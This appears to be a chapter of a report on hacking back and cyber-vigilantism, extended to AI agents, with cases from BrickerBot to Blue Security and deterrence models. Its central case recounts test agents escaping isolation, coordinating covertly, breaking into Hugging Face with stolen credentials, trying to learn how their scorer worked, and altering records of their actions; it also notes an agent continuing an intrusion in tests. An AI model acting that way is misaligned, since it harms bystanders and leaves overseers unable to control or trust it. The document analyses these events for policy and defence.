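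BrickerBot, which security researchers discovered in 2017, searched for cameras, routers and other connected devices that still had weak or factory-set passwords. It deliberately damaged their software, so badly that many no longer worked. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, gave the news site Bleeping Computer a reason that resembles the argument from oversight lag. Criminals had used botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, for enormous attacks in 2016, and a device that no longer worked could not be added to one. Janit0r had expected the industry to respond to the attacks, but decided after some months that conventional measures would not solve the problem quickly enough.

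Janit0r claimed to have disabled two million devices by April 2017 and more than ten million by the end of the year, when the project ended. Nobody has confirmed those totals, but some of the damage is easier to trace. Customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian internet provider, lost their connections that April when their modems stopped working, and some waited more than a week for a repair or replacement. Janit0r claimed responsibility for that outage and for another that summer, which affected tens of thousands of modems in India.

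BrickerBot mostly harmed customers who had never heard of the problem, rather than the criminals or the manufacturers who had sold insecure devices. Some of these customers may have needed their connection to call for help. Janit0r could not know, because the program tested whether a device was insecure and not what depended on it. An AI agent could in principle check what depends on a device before acting. But the tests of 2026 give little reason to rely on its judgement, since Claude Opus 4.7 continued an intrusion after concluding that the company was real.

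Most online vigilantism involves no such technical skill. *Understanding Cyber-Vigilantism* (2016) starts from Johnston's conditions and tries to distinguish online vigilantism from other harmful conduct online. The sociologist Daniel Trottier (2017) describes digital vigilantism as coordinated retaliation by people who are collectively offended by what someone has done. They usually publish the target's name, address or employer, and the target may then face hostile attention for years. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit wrongly linked a missing student to the attack, and his family received abuse while they were still looking for him.

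These groups resemble Wilke's mobs more closely than Janit0r does. They gather quickly around an accusation, and each member contributes so little that they seem unlikely to be punished. An AI company whose agent has broken into a stranger's system would be an easy target for exposure because it has a public name and named staff, which the operator of a malicious agent usually lacks.

### Companies that acted for themselves

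In January 2010 Google disclosed the intrusion it had traced to a server in Taiwan and said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. The press reported that Google staff had entered that server, which Google did not mention in its announcement. An unauthorised entry would be vigilantism by Bateson's definition, because Google would have been using illegal means to investigate an offence. It would not meet several of Johnston's conditions, since no movement was involved and Google reportedly looked at the server without damaging it.

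Google also behaved very differently from a mob. It publicly penalized China only by changing its own business, and it apparently cared more about finding out what had happened and who else was affected than about hurting anyone.

Few surveys have asked about retaliation directly. In 2012 the security company nCircle asked 181 people at the Black Hat security conference whether they had ever engaged in "retaliatory hacking". Sixty-four per cent answered never, 23 per cent once and 13 per cent frequently. The total of 36 per cent doesn't show that companies often hack back, though people still cite it as evidence that they do.

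nCircle surveyed individuals at a hackers' conference and did not choose them to represent companies. Some may have retaliated at home, or on behalf of a government. The question left "retaliatory hacking" undefined, so one person may have meant scanning an attacker's address and another destroying a server. Respondents who had retaliated had a reason to deny it, even in an anonymous survey, while others may have exaggerated. Thirteen per cent of 181 is about 24 people. The survey shows that some security specialists were willing to say they had retaliated, but it provides almost no evidence of how many firms had approved retaliation.

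A case from October 2026 is harder to classify. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting project, sells AI security tools to government and business. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a fuller account based on the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Its agents then got in through commercial programs that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and internal chats about advanced models.

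Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, a standing invitation for outsiders to find and report security flaws within set rules, so it is too simple to call the entry uninvited, as some people did. Anthropic says Cathedral did not fully follow the rules or accurately disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. The legal question is therefore what the invitation allowed, and whether it could cover software that belonged to somebody else.

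Cathedral called the test a warning to American companies, while Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the consequences for national security. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post and thought the researchers had found a significant problem that Anthropic could have managed better. Anthropic says its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

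People familiar with the test said that Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading AI developers. It was not punishing Anthropic for a wrong or recovering anything of its own, but drawing attention to these problems could count as preventing future offences. It would then be vigilantism by Bateson's definition if the entry went beyond Anthropic's permission. But a security company also gains customers by breaking into a famous target, and outsiders cannot tell how much that mattered to Cathedral. If seeking commercial publicity were enough to make someone a vigilante whenever a test exceeded its terms, many contract disputes would count as vigilantism.

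### Firms with assets and individuals without

The research on street crime is most applicable to public opinion. If the Dutch findings hold for cyberattacks, people will sympathize less with a victim who strikes back when the response does more harm, and more when the victim had asked for help and received none. Many victims of the October 2026 wave of attacks were in that position. However, a company's directors may not approve a counterstrike even if the public would sympathize.

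A company has more alternatives than the residents of Wilke's township. It can hire investigators, ask a court for an order, claim on its insurance or pay for better defences. Some of these failed in October, when security firms turned victims away, but a victim who waited a few days for an investigator was still better placed than a family that expected no police. Insurance may also make revenge less attractive. A firm that has recovered its losses gains little from a counterstrike. Liability policies also commonly exclude deliberate illegal acts, so the firm might have to pay for any damage it caused.

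Fear of punishment should also affect companies more than it affects most people in a crowd. Wilke's alarms worked by making households easier for the police to find, and a registered company is already easy to find because it has an address. It also has records and staff who may testify against it, and it can lose contracts and customers even if no prosecutor acts. Nikiforakis's players held back when they risked only small sums, whereas a company that provokes a capable attacker risks having its whole business shut down for several days.

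But American companies have so far had little reason to expect punishment. Nobody prosecuted Google, and the FBI's inquiry into the banks ended without charges. In South Africa, news about the pursuit of vigilantes affected people who had thought arrest unlikely. If companies react similarly, one well-publicised prosecution might discourage more counterstrikes than a stricter statute that nobody enforces. The August 2026 memorandum weakens deterrence for vetted companies by giving them a way to act with the government's approval.

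Employees might also act without the directors' approval. A security engineer who has spent a week dealing with an intruder may have the skill and access to strike back without asking the lawyers. That engineer resembles the people in the vigilantism studies more than the company does, and may be angrier. The nCircle survey has faults, but its respondents were such people. Company policy can deter them if they fear losing their jobs, but only if managers are likely to find out.

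Anonymous individuals have fewer reasons to hold back. Janit0r had no customers to lose and, as far as is publicly known, was never identified by the police or by the criminals whose botnets BrickerBot disrupted. Such a person is in much the same position as a player in the original version of the laboratory game, who could punish without fear of revenge. Punishment helped the group in that version, but the players could see who had contributed nothing, whereas Janit0r could see only which devices were insecure.

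Very few people have had the skill and patience to do what Janit0r did, which has probably limited this kind of vigilantism more than the law has. The espionage campaign of 2025 showed that AI can already do most of the tactical work of an intrusion, and it could do the same for someone who wanted to punish intruders. Better policing and faster action against dangerous devices might reduce the wish to punish them. But Wilke's results suggest that improved service would not be enough for people who think nobody can find them.

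## Knowing who is behind an attacking agent

Anyone who strikes back has to choose a target based on attribution, which means working out which machine, operator and intention lie behind an attack. The machine may belong to a bystander, the operator may be a respectable company, and perhaps nobody intended harm. All three were true of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Machine, operator and intention

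A victim can usually see only the computer that connected directly to its network. That computer may be a rented machine that the attacker will soon abandon, or belong to an earlier victim. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a hijacked server on which an intruder was running AI agents. Files on the server documented break-ins at at least 14 companies. If one of those companies had traced the attack and struck back, it would have hit the server's owner, who was also a victim.

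Finding the operator is harder. Investigators have traditionally recognised hacking groups by their tools, coding habits and working hours. These signs are less useful when several groups use the same model to write their code and an agent works around the clock. Knowing which model an agent uses isn't enough to identify its operator, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In a report on detecting such agents for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that attackers also divide their work among several models and platforms, so each provider may see too little to recognise an attack.

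An account can also lead to another victim, as the stolen access key in the ShinyHunters intrusions would have. In the OALABS case, the intruder broke into a software developer's server in February 2026 and used the developer's copy of Claude Code. The same logs contained both the developer's web design projects and the intruder's attacks.

When a person breaks into a computer, the break-in is good evidence that somebody wanted it. That doesn't hold for a rogue agent, or for one that an outsider has hijacked with planted instructions. A victim of such an agent could identify the right machine and operator and still blame the wrong party. Dave Gerry, who runs the security company Bugcrowd, expects attacks on companies' agents to become the most common kind of attack, according to Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*.

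The operator's instructions are not conclusive either. The intruder in the OALABS case told the models that everything was part of an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two AI tools recorded only ten policy violations between them. A company that obtained those instructions might have mistaken a thief for an authorised tester who had gone beyond the scope of the test.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

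In early July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but by 8 July they had found ways around both restrictions through a shared service that supplied them with software. They used the service as a message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

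On 9 July an agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on Modal's servers. Modal says the application was open to the public without a password and was designed to run any code sent to it. Modal also says the intruder did not compromise Modal's own platform. The agents launched the rest of the campaign from the application. They also stored data in a stranger's account at another company, using a login that was already exposed online.

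The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July the agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets while processing it. Later that day they ran their own commands on those servers. Within 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They then collected passwords and keys, copied four private code repositories and downloaded private benchmark files. They also searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their test, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation published in September.

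Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 9 July to 13 July, when its staff cut off access. The agents spent the first two days on preparations elsewhere and entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, excerpted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, they stayed for roughly two and a half days, and no human directed the individual steps. The only customer content they reached was five datasets connected with the benchmark and a related one.

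### How the victim investigated

A language model that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face find the intrusion. But several of Hugging Face's tools had raised signals that nobody connected during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). After the discovery, staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to the police.

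They then had to interpret thousands of actions, many of which the agents had encrypted. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the material to commercial AI models, which noze names as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' guardrails, the same kind that context bombs rely on, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

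Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The model helped staff do in hours what would normally take days. The decoding mattered because a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Hugging Face advised other companies to have their own model tested and ready before an attack, but did not conclude that commercial models should drop their guardrails. Preparing a model is easier for a company with spare AI hardware than for a small business.

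Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's network. According to a timeline quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad during a "counter-intervention" to stop the intrusion. It is unclear from that term whether the application's owner had agreed. Hugging Face was only collecting evidence if it had the owner's permission, but otherwise it may have hacked back. It would be hard to say, though, what counts as unauthorised on an application that runs code for anybody.

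The logs support Stewart Baker's view that victims learn a lot by investigating beyond their own networks, but they did not reveal the operator. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it had a record of more than 17,000 events and could say that the attacker's software appeared to be built on a security research tool. It did not know which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an unrestricted open-weight model, but neither guess was right.

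### How the operator came to light

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from the storage account the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

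Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. So it had evidence naming the operator by 20 July at the latest. But the address alone would not have justified an accusation, because attackers often pass through other victims' systems, and the agents had broken into OpenAI's research network as well. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, could still attribute the attack only to an AI agent framework.

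OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, and that they had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them, however, already had a way to produce the required answers. Their written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their results.

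Whichever motive mattered more, nobody at OpenAI had wanted the break-in. To establish the agents' reasons, Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, with access to records that no victim could have seen. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until someone corroborated it, since it also advertised how capable the models were. The September investigation partly corroborated the account. Investigators followed chains of public links that the agents had left behind and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own evidence.

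### Whom a counterstrike would have hit

The table shows what a counterstrike could have achieved on each date. No one struck back at the agents' operator, so the last two columns are judgements based on the published timelines.

| Date | What Hugging Face knew or could see | Likely target | What a strike would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 July | No break-in yet | None | Losing the launchpad might have delayed the agents |
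| 11–12 July | Scattered alerts | The Modal customer's application | One of several routes |
| 13 July, before the cut-off | An intrusion by an unknown party | The same application, or the stranger's storage account | One of several routes, for a few hours |
| 13–19 July, after the cut-off | An AI agent was responsible, operator unknown | The same bystanders, or a group suspected by mistake | Nothing at Hugging Face |
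| 20 July | Evidence pointing to OpenAI | OpenAI | Little, since OpenAI was already ending the tests |
| From 21 July | OpenAI's public admission | OpenAI | Nothing, so a strike would have been punishment |

The best time to strike back was the weekend of 11 and 12 July, when the agents were spreading through Hugging Face's systems. But the company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so its staff probably didn't understand what was happening until Monday. Only an automatic counterstrike would have been fast enough, and it would have hit the last visible machine without anyone checking whose it was.

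Disabling the Modal customer's application would have removed an important base, but the agents had others. They relayed data through web services that many other people use, such as link shorteners and a screenshot tool. They also sent orders to the hijacked servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Hugging Face could break that connection without touching anyone else's computer, and could have asked Modal to suspend the application.

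Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's research network. A strike on that network might have stopped them sooner, but it might also have destroyed the transcripts that later explained the attack, and Hugging Face had no good reason to suspect OpenAI then. A warning to OpenAI's security team would have been safer if anyone had known to send one. The two companies were in contact on 17 July but did not realize that the agents were OpenAI's, which shows that contacting the operator helps only when at least one side suspects whose agents they are.

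Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face or the US government would then have had the same incomplete evidence during the week of 13 July, but much more pressure to act on it. The August 2026 memorandum is aimed at foreign criminal groups, so on its face it would not have covered an American company's test.

### Why a good clue may not be enough

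A victim can reason correctly and still suspect the wrong party. Suppose a company finds an agent in its network and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a criminal group is behind it, a 25 per cent chance that a state is, and a 5 per cent chance that it is a runaway test. The company then discovers that the agent ignored customers' payment details and copied only the answers to an AI benchmark. It judges that the probability of this behaviour is 0.2 for a criminal group's agent, 0.1 for a state's and 0.9 for a runaway test.

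To update its estimates, the company multiplies each starting estimate by the probability of the clue. It then divides each product by the sum of all three, which is 0.21.

| Explanation | Starting estimate | Probability of the clue | Product | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 70% | 0.2 | 0.140 | 67% |
| State | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 12% |
| Runaway test | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | 21% |

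The clue has raised the company's estimate of the chance of a runaway test from 5 to 21 per cent, which is a move in the right direction if the agent did come from one. Although the clue is strong, a criminal group still looks about three times as likely, because the company started out thinking that runaway tests were very rare.

A second clue of the same strength would raise the probability of a runaway test to 57 per cent and lower that of a criminal group to 39, but only if it is independent of the first. For example, the company would learn almost nothing new from finding that the agent had also searched for the benchmark's name, because an agent looking for the answers would naturally do that.

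The starting estimates matter just as much. A company that began with 60 per cent for criminals and 20 per cent for each of the others would reach 56 per cent for a runaway test after the first clue alone. Before July 2026, few victims would have started near 20 per cent for a runaway test. After that summer's disclosures, a higher estimate is reasonable, but nobody knows how high, because victims and developers have missed some of these incidents and criminals' use of agents has also grown.

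An estimated 67 per cent chance that a criminal group is operating the agent is also a poor basis for a counterstrike. It leaves a one-in-three chance that the operator is someone else, and it doesn't identify the group. If there were also an even chance that the visible machine belonged to a bystander, a counterstrike would have only about a one-in-three chance of hitting a criminal's own machine.

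### False trails

The calculation assumes that the attacker did not plant the clue. Attackers planted false clues in Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the official website, the wireless network and other computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. Parts of the code resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, while other similarities pointed to Chinese groups.

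The strongest link to Lazarus was a hidden record of the tools used to build the program, which matched a record in one of the group's earlier programs. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the code relied on newer tools than the record listed. Somebody had copied the record to incriminate Lazarus. The US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack in October 2020, more than two and a half years after it happened.

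A South Korean company that had struck back at North Korea in the first week would therefore have acted on evidence that an attacker had made for that purpose. In the invented example, suppose a state knows what victims look for and has its agent copy benchmark answers to imitate a runaway test. The probability of seeing this clue if a state is responsible then rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If nothing else changes, the new estimates are 34 per cent for a criminal group, 55 per cent for a state and 11 per cent for a runaway test. The state is now the most likely explanation, but a company would reach these estimates only if it had considered that the clue might be faked.

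Agents probably make it easier to disguise an attack as someone else's. A model can write code in another group's style or leave comments in another language, which used to require some skill. Malicious operators also have a new reason to make an attack look like a test that got out of control, because a victim who thinks the intrusion is an accident is more likely to try to call the developer than to retaliate. Being able to shift the blame also weakens deterrence, because the attacker has less to fear.

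A rogue agent can leave a false trail without anyone planning it. Concealment normally looks like evidence of guilt, but the agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test when they used other people's credentials, encrypted their work and tried to remove traces of it. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had also altered the record of their own actions. The written reasoning the researchers saw about these changes was about the automatic scorer, not human investigators.

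### Agent identifiers and signed traffic

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest attaching a lasting credential to an agent's traffic, like a number plate, that the systems it contacts could check cryptographically. They would begin with critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. Governments would have to require or reward the use of these credentials, standards bodies agree on a common format, companies that provide agents issue them, and infrastructure operators check and record them.

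A similar scheme, Web Bot Auth, already exists for ordinary web traffic, and Cloudflare has promoted it since 2025. A bot's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The bot signs its requests with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. A valid signature proves that the sender holds the secret key, but not that the request is harmless. The scheme works only if bot operators sign their requests and websites, or the companies that handle traffic for them, check the signatures.

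Honest operators have a reason to take part in these schemes because websites can let in bots they recognise and block or slow the rest. A malicious operator gains nothing from being recognised and can pose as a human visitor, steal a key or hijack an agent that already has one. The schemes are therefore better at identifying honest agents than malicious ones. A site owner who sees a signature from a known shopping agent knows whom to contact about a problem. If most honest agents had identifiers, site owners would have reason to suspect agents without them, but these would include older or home-made tools run by honest people.

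Identifiers would probably not have exposed OpenAI in July. The agents reached Hugging Face through someone else's application, using other people's credentials, so an identifier OpenAI had attached to the agents' traffic would most likely have been lost at the first relay. Identifiers would help more with an agent that misbehaves while using its normal connection.

### Logs and shared warnings

AI providers' logs can reveal more, because they can contain an agent's instructions and reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's records are the main basis for what is known about intention in the Hugging Face incident. For such records to help victims, providers would have to keep them, search them when another company reports an attack, and share what they find. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent experts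 to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from test environments or faking results.

A malicious operator can avoid a provider's logs by running an open-weight model on private hardware, or mislead investigators by using a stolen account. The logs may also be inaccurate because agents can disguise their actions. Wijk and colleagues found disguised actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The tests were small, but more thorough disguises would have been harder to notice. Investigators should therefore compare a provider's logs with the victim's, as OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually did.

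Attackers sometimes leave logs behind. Cisco Talos, a security research group, has collected many records of instructions to AI tools from machines where people had used the tools. OALABS obtained its evidence this way without anyone hacking back, because the owner of the hijacked server copied the intruder's files before cleaning the machine. The owner of the last machine a victim can trace may be the victim's best source of evidence, and a counterstrike on that machine could destroy the evidence.

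Mittelsteadt and colleagues make other proposals that don't depend on the attacker's cooperation. They want governments and philanthropists to pay for decoys that attract and study agents, and companies that already run decoys to start recording agents' behaviour. AI companies would work with defenders on tools that sort alerts automatically. Industry groups or standards bodies would write a common format for warnings about agents. Governments, AI companies and cloud providers would set up an international exchange to combine those warnings and coordinate action against attackers.

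Attackers can still evade a decoy they recognise or send false warnings to an exchange. Decoys and better sorting of alerts would mainly help a victim notice an agent, not identify its operator. The exchange could help more with identification, because it could connect evidence that different companies hold. At Hugging Face, the breakthrough came when two companies compared lists of stolen credentials.

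However, an exchange can match only what its members have noticed and reported. OpenAI could not have reported the Hugging Face credentials before 20 July, when it found them. Hugging Face might have circulated the OpenAI address before then if its staff had spotted it. OpenAI had an earlier opportunity on 27 June, when its monitoring picked up suspicious activity inside its research network and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

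## Retaliation and harm to bystanders

A victim who identifies the attacker correctly can still make matters worse by striking back. The attacker may respond with a bigger attack, the exchange may harm bystanders, or a government may interpret it as an attack on its country. These dangers have different causes, and a precaution against one may do nothing about another, though critics of hacking back tend not to distinguish them.

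Escalation, in which each side answers the other with something stronger, depends on what the attacker wants and can do. It can follow even if the victim hits the right machine. Harm to bystanders depends on who else relies on the systems involved, and it can occur without hostile intent. The Welchia worm, for example, was meant to repair computers but disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems. States become involved when a strike reaches their systems or when they blame the wrong party for a strike.

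*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a mistake of that last kind that nearly had serious consequences in 1998. While the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, someone was taking sensitive data from US military networks through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

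### Deterrence when the victim is unsure who attacked

One argument for striking back is that the threat of retaliation deters attackers. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky built a mathematical model of when such a threat works. In the model, one defender faces several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and decides whether to take it. The defender sees only a signal of who struck, such as the location of a server or the style of the code, and then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

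The defender can make three kinds of error. In a false alarm, the defender detects an attack that isn't happening. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, which turned out to be a simulated attack run for the party's Michigan branch. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as when Iran blamed the damage from the Stuxnet worm on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker, as the US did in 1998.

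An attacker loses one unit if the defender retaliates against it. It therefore attacks only if:

gain from attacking > probability of retaliation after an attack − probability of retaliation without one

The last term accounts for false alarms, which can lead the defender to retaliate against someone who did nothing. The defender gains an amount *y*, smaller than one, from retaliating, but also loses one unit if the target is innocent, for a net payoff of *y* − 1. It therefore retaliates only if it puts the probability of guilt above 1 − *y*. If *y* is a quarter, the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

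Under these rules, unrelated attackers affect one another's behavior. If one attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after any signal and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too.

Better detection can backfire. In an example with invented numbers, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia each have a one-in-three chance of getting an opportunity to attack. Iran at first misses a third of all attacks. Every Israeli attack it notices produces signal A, while the Saudi attacks it notices are split evenly between signal A and signal B. Signal A therefore usually means Israel, and signal B always means Saudi Arabia, so Iran is sure enough of the attacker's identity to retaliate after either signal.

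Iran then improves its sensors and stops missing Israeli attacks, but the newly detected ones produce signal B, which makes them look like Saudi attacks. At the old rates of attack, the probability that signal B means a Saudi attack would now be only 38 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating after it. Saudi Arabia risked retaliation only after signal B, so it now attacks whenever it can. This lowers the probability that signal A means an Israeli attack to 62 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating altogether and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

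| | Old sensors | New sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | One in three | None |
| Final probability that signal A means Israel | 76% | 67% |
| Final probability that signal B means Saudi Arabia | 100% | 50% |
| Iran retaliates | After either signal | Never |
| Israel attacks, when it has the opportunity | 80% | 100% |
| Saudi Arabia attacks, when it has the opportunity | 50% | 100% |
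| Overall chance of an attack | 43% | 67% |

Better detection doesn't usually weaken deterrence. In the model, it always strengthens deterrence if it catches everyone's attacks equally well and doesn't change how well attackers are identified. Reducing false alarms also always strengthens deterrence. A company should therefore be able to install decoys that catch every kind of agent without weakening deterrence. But a tool can weaken deterrence if it detects more of one group's agents while making them look like another group's.

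Even a clue that identifies an attacker with certainty can weaken deterrence. Suppose the US learns to look for a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When an attack from a North Korean server lacks the code, the US suspects a false alarm and is less willing to respond. In another worked example in the paper, learning to look for such a clue raises the rate of attack from a quarter to a third. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), a plain-language article, advises the US to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back when it isn't.

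### Where the model fits firms and AI agents

Much of this applies to companies as well as governments. A firm also faces many possible attackers, sees only ambiguous evidence and would rather avoid an attack than avenge one. Criminals who use AI agents presumably weigh gains against risks, as attackers do in the model.

Other assumptions fit less well. To deter, retaliation has to hurt the attacker, but a criminal who works from a hijacked server loses little when a victim disables it. Attackers also have to expect retaliation. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, analyse a similar game in which the defender can advertise its ability to retaliate, and find that this sometimes deters an attack. A company can hardly advertise a counterstrike that would be a crime, and attackers won't be deterred by a threat they don't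 know about.

Another difference is that the defender in the model suffers a loss for hitting an innocent party, while a company that nobody sues or prosecutes may lose very little, so it will strike on weaker evidence. In the model, this would count as an improvement, because a more aggressive defender deters more attacks. The innocent party's losses are counted only to the extent that the defender suffers for them.

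Deterrence assumes that someone decides to attack, but a rogue agent's operator never made that decision, so no threat could have changed it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well in a test, and there is no sign that a threat against OpenAI's servers would have affected what they did. One of Anthropic's models stopped once it saw evidence that its target was real, so telling an agent that its target is real may work better than threatening its operator. A developer can be deterred from carelessness, but lawsuits and regulators can do that without anyone attacking a server.

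Rogue agents may also make malicious ones harder to deter. In the model, a rogue agent would be an attacker that strikes at the same rate whatever the defender threatens. The more often rogue agents attack, the less certain a victim can be that a criminal was responsible, and the more easily criminals can pass off their attacks as other people's accidents. The paper doesn't discuss AI agents, but this follows from its argument about suspicion.

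The model also ends when the defender retaliates, so the attacker never replies.

### Blue Security

Blue Security, an Israeli company, faced such retaliation in 2006. Roughly half a million people had joined its list of those who didn't want junk email, and they installed a small program called Blue Frog to report spam. According to *Under Attack, Spam Fighter Folds* (Singel, 2006), the company first asked the spammers, the businesses they advertised and those businesses' internet providers to have members' addresses removed. If that failed, it wrote a script that let each recipient's computer send an opt-out request to the advertised website. If the site offered no other means of contact, the program entered the request in the site's order form.

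Hundreds of thousands of requests could arrive at once. The Washington Post, quoted in *Spammers Win One* (Schneier, 2006), reported that the traffic disrupted spammers' ability to send email to anyone. People disagreed at the time about whether this was hacking back. Peter Swire, a law professor who had joined the company's advisory board, said that each computer sent one request per piece of spam, which US spam law allows. Anne Mitchell, who ran an institute on spam policy, thought that filling order forms with these requests broke computer-crime laws.

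The method worked for a while. By the company's account, six of the ten largest spam operations agreed to remove its members from their lists. But a Russian-speaking spammer known as PharmaMaster fought back. Members received threatening messages, including one that said their spam would increase 10 to 20 times unless they removed Blue Frog (UPI's *Security company loses spat with spammers* (2006)). UPI repeats a newspaper report that hackers had stolen part of the membership database. Singel thought it more likely that the spammer had used Blue Security's own tool to remove members' addresses from a mailing list, then identified them by comparing the result with the original.

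The attacks that followed overwhelmed servers with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. *Email from Guy Rosen at Blue Security*, which Hale published for the SANS Internet Storm Center, contains a Blue Security employee's account of the first week. The table combines this account with press reports.

| Date in May 2006 | What happened to Blue Security | Who else suffered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Members received threats | People who had never joined received them too |
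| 2 | Its website became unreachable outside Israel, and traffic flooded its servers | Several hosting companies |
| 2 | It sent visitors to its old blog on the TypePad service, which came under attack within the hour | Thousands of bloggers |
| 3 | Traffic flooded the provider that directed visitors to its web address | That provider's other customers |
| 16–17 | It announced that it was giving up, and its site went down within minutes | About 2,000 businesses that shared a protection service with it |

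Blue Security's chief executive, Eran Reshef, admitted in The Register's *Blue Security calls it quits after attack by renegade spammer* (2006) that sending visitors to TypePad had been a mistake and that he had not expected the spammer to attack so many others. He closed the service two weeks after the attacks began. He said the alternative was a "full-scale cyber-war that we just don't have the authority to start".

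The attack continued after Blue Security surrendered. The company had by then hired Prolexic, a firm that protects websites against floods of traffic. The attackers bypassed Prolexic by attacking UltraDNS, the company it relied on to direct visitors to its customers' sites. Krebs (2006), in *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down*, reports that about 80 per cent of Prolexic's customers went offline, and that most had been down for nine hours when he wrote. Prolexic's customers included banks, insurers and payment processors.

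Blue Security said in its closing statement, quoted in iTnews' *Blue Security stops anti-spam operations*, that hundreds of thousands of other websites had been taken down. The company had a reason to describe its enemy as unstoppable, but the scale of the damage isn't seriously in doubt. The head of Tucows, a large domain registrar, gave a similar figure for websites and mail servers at his company alone, and Prolexic's founder said how many of his own customers were affected.

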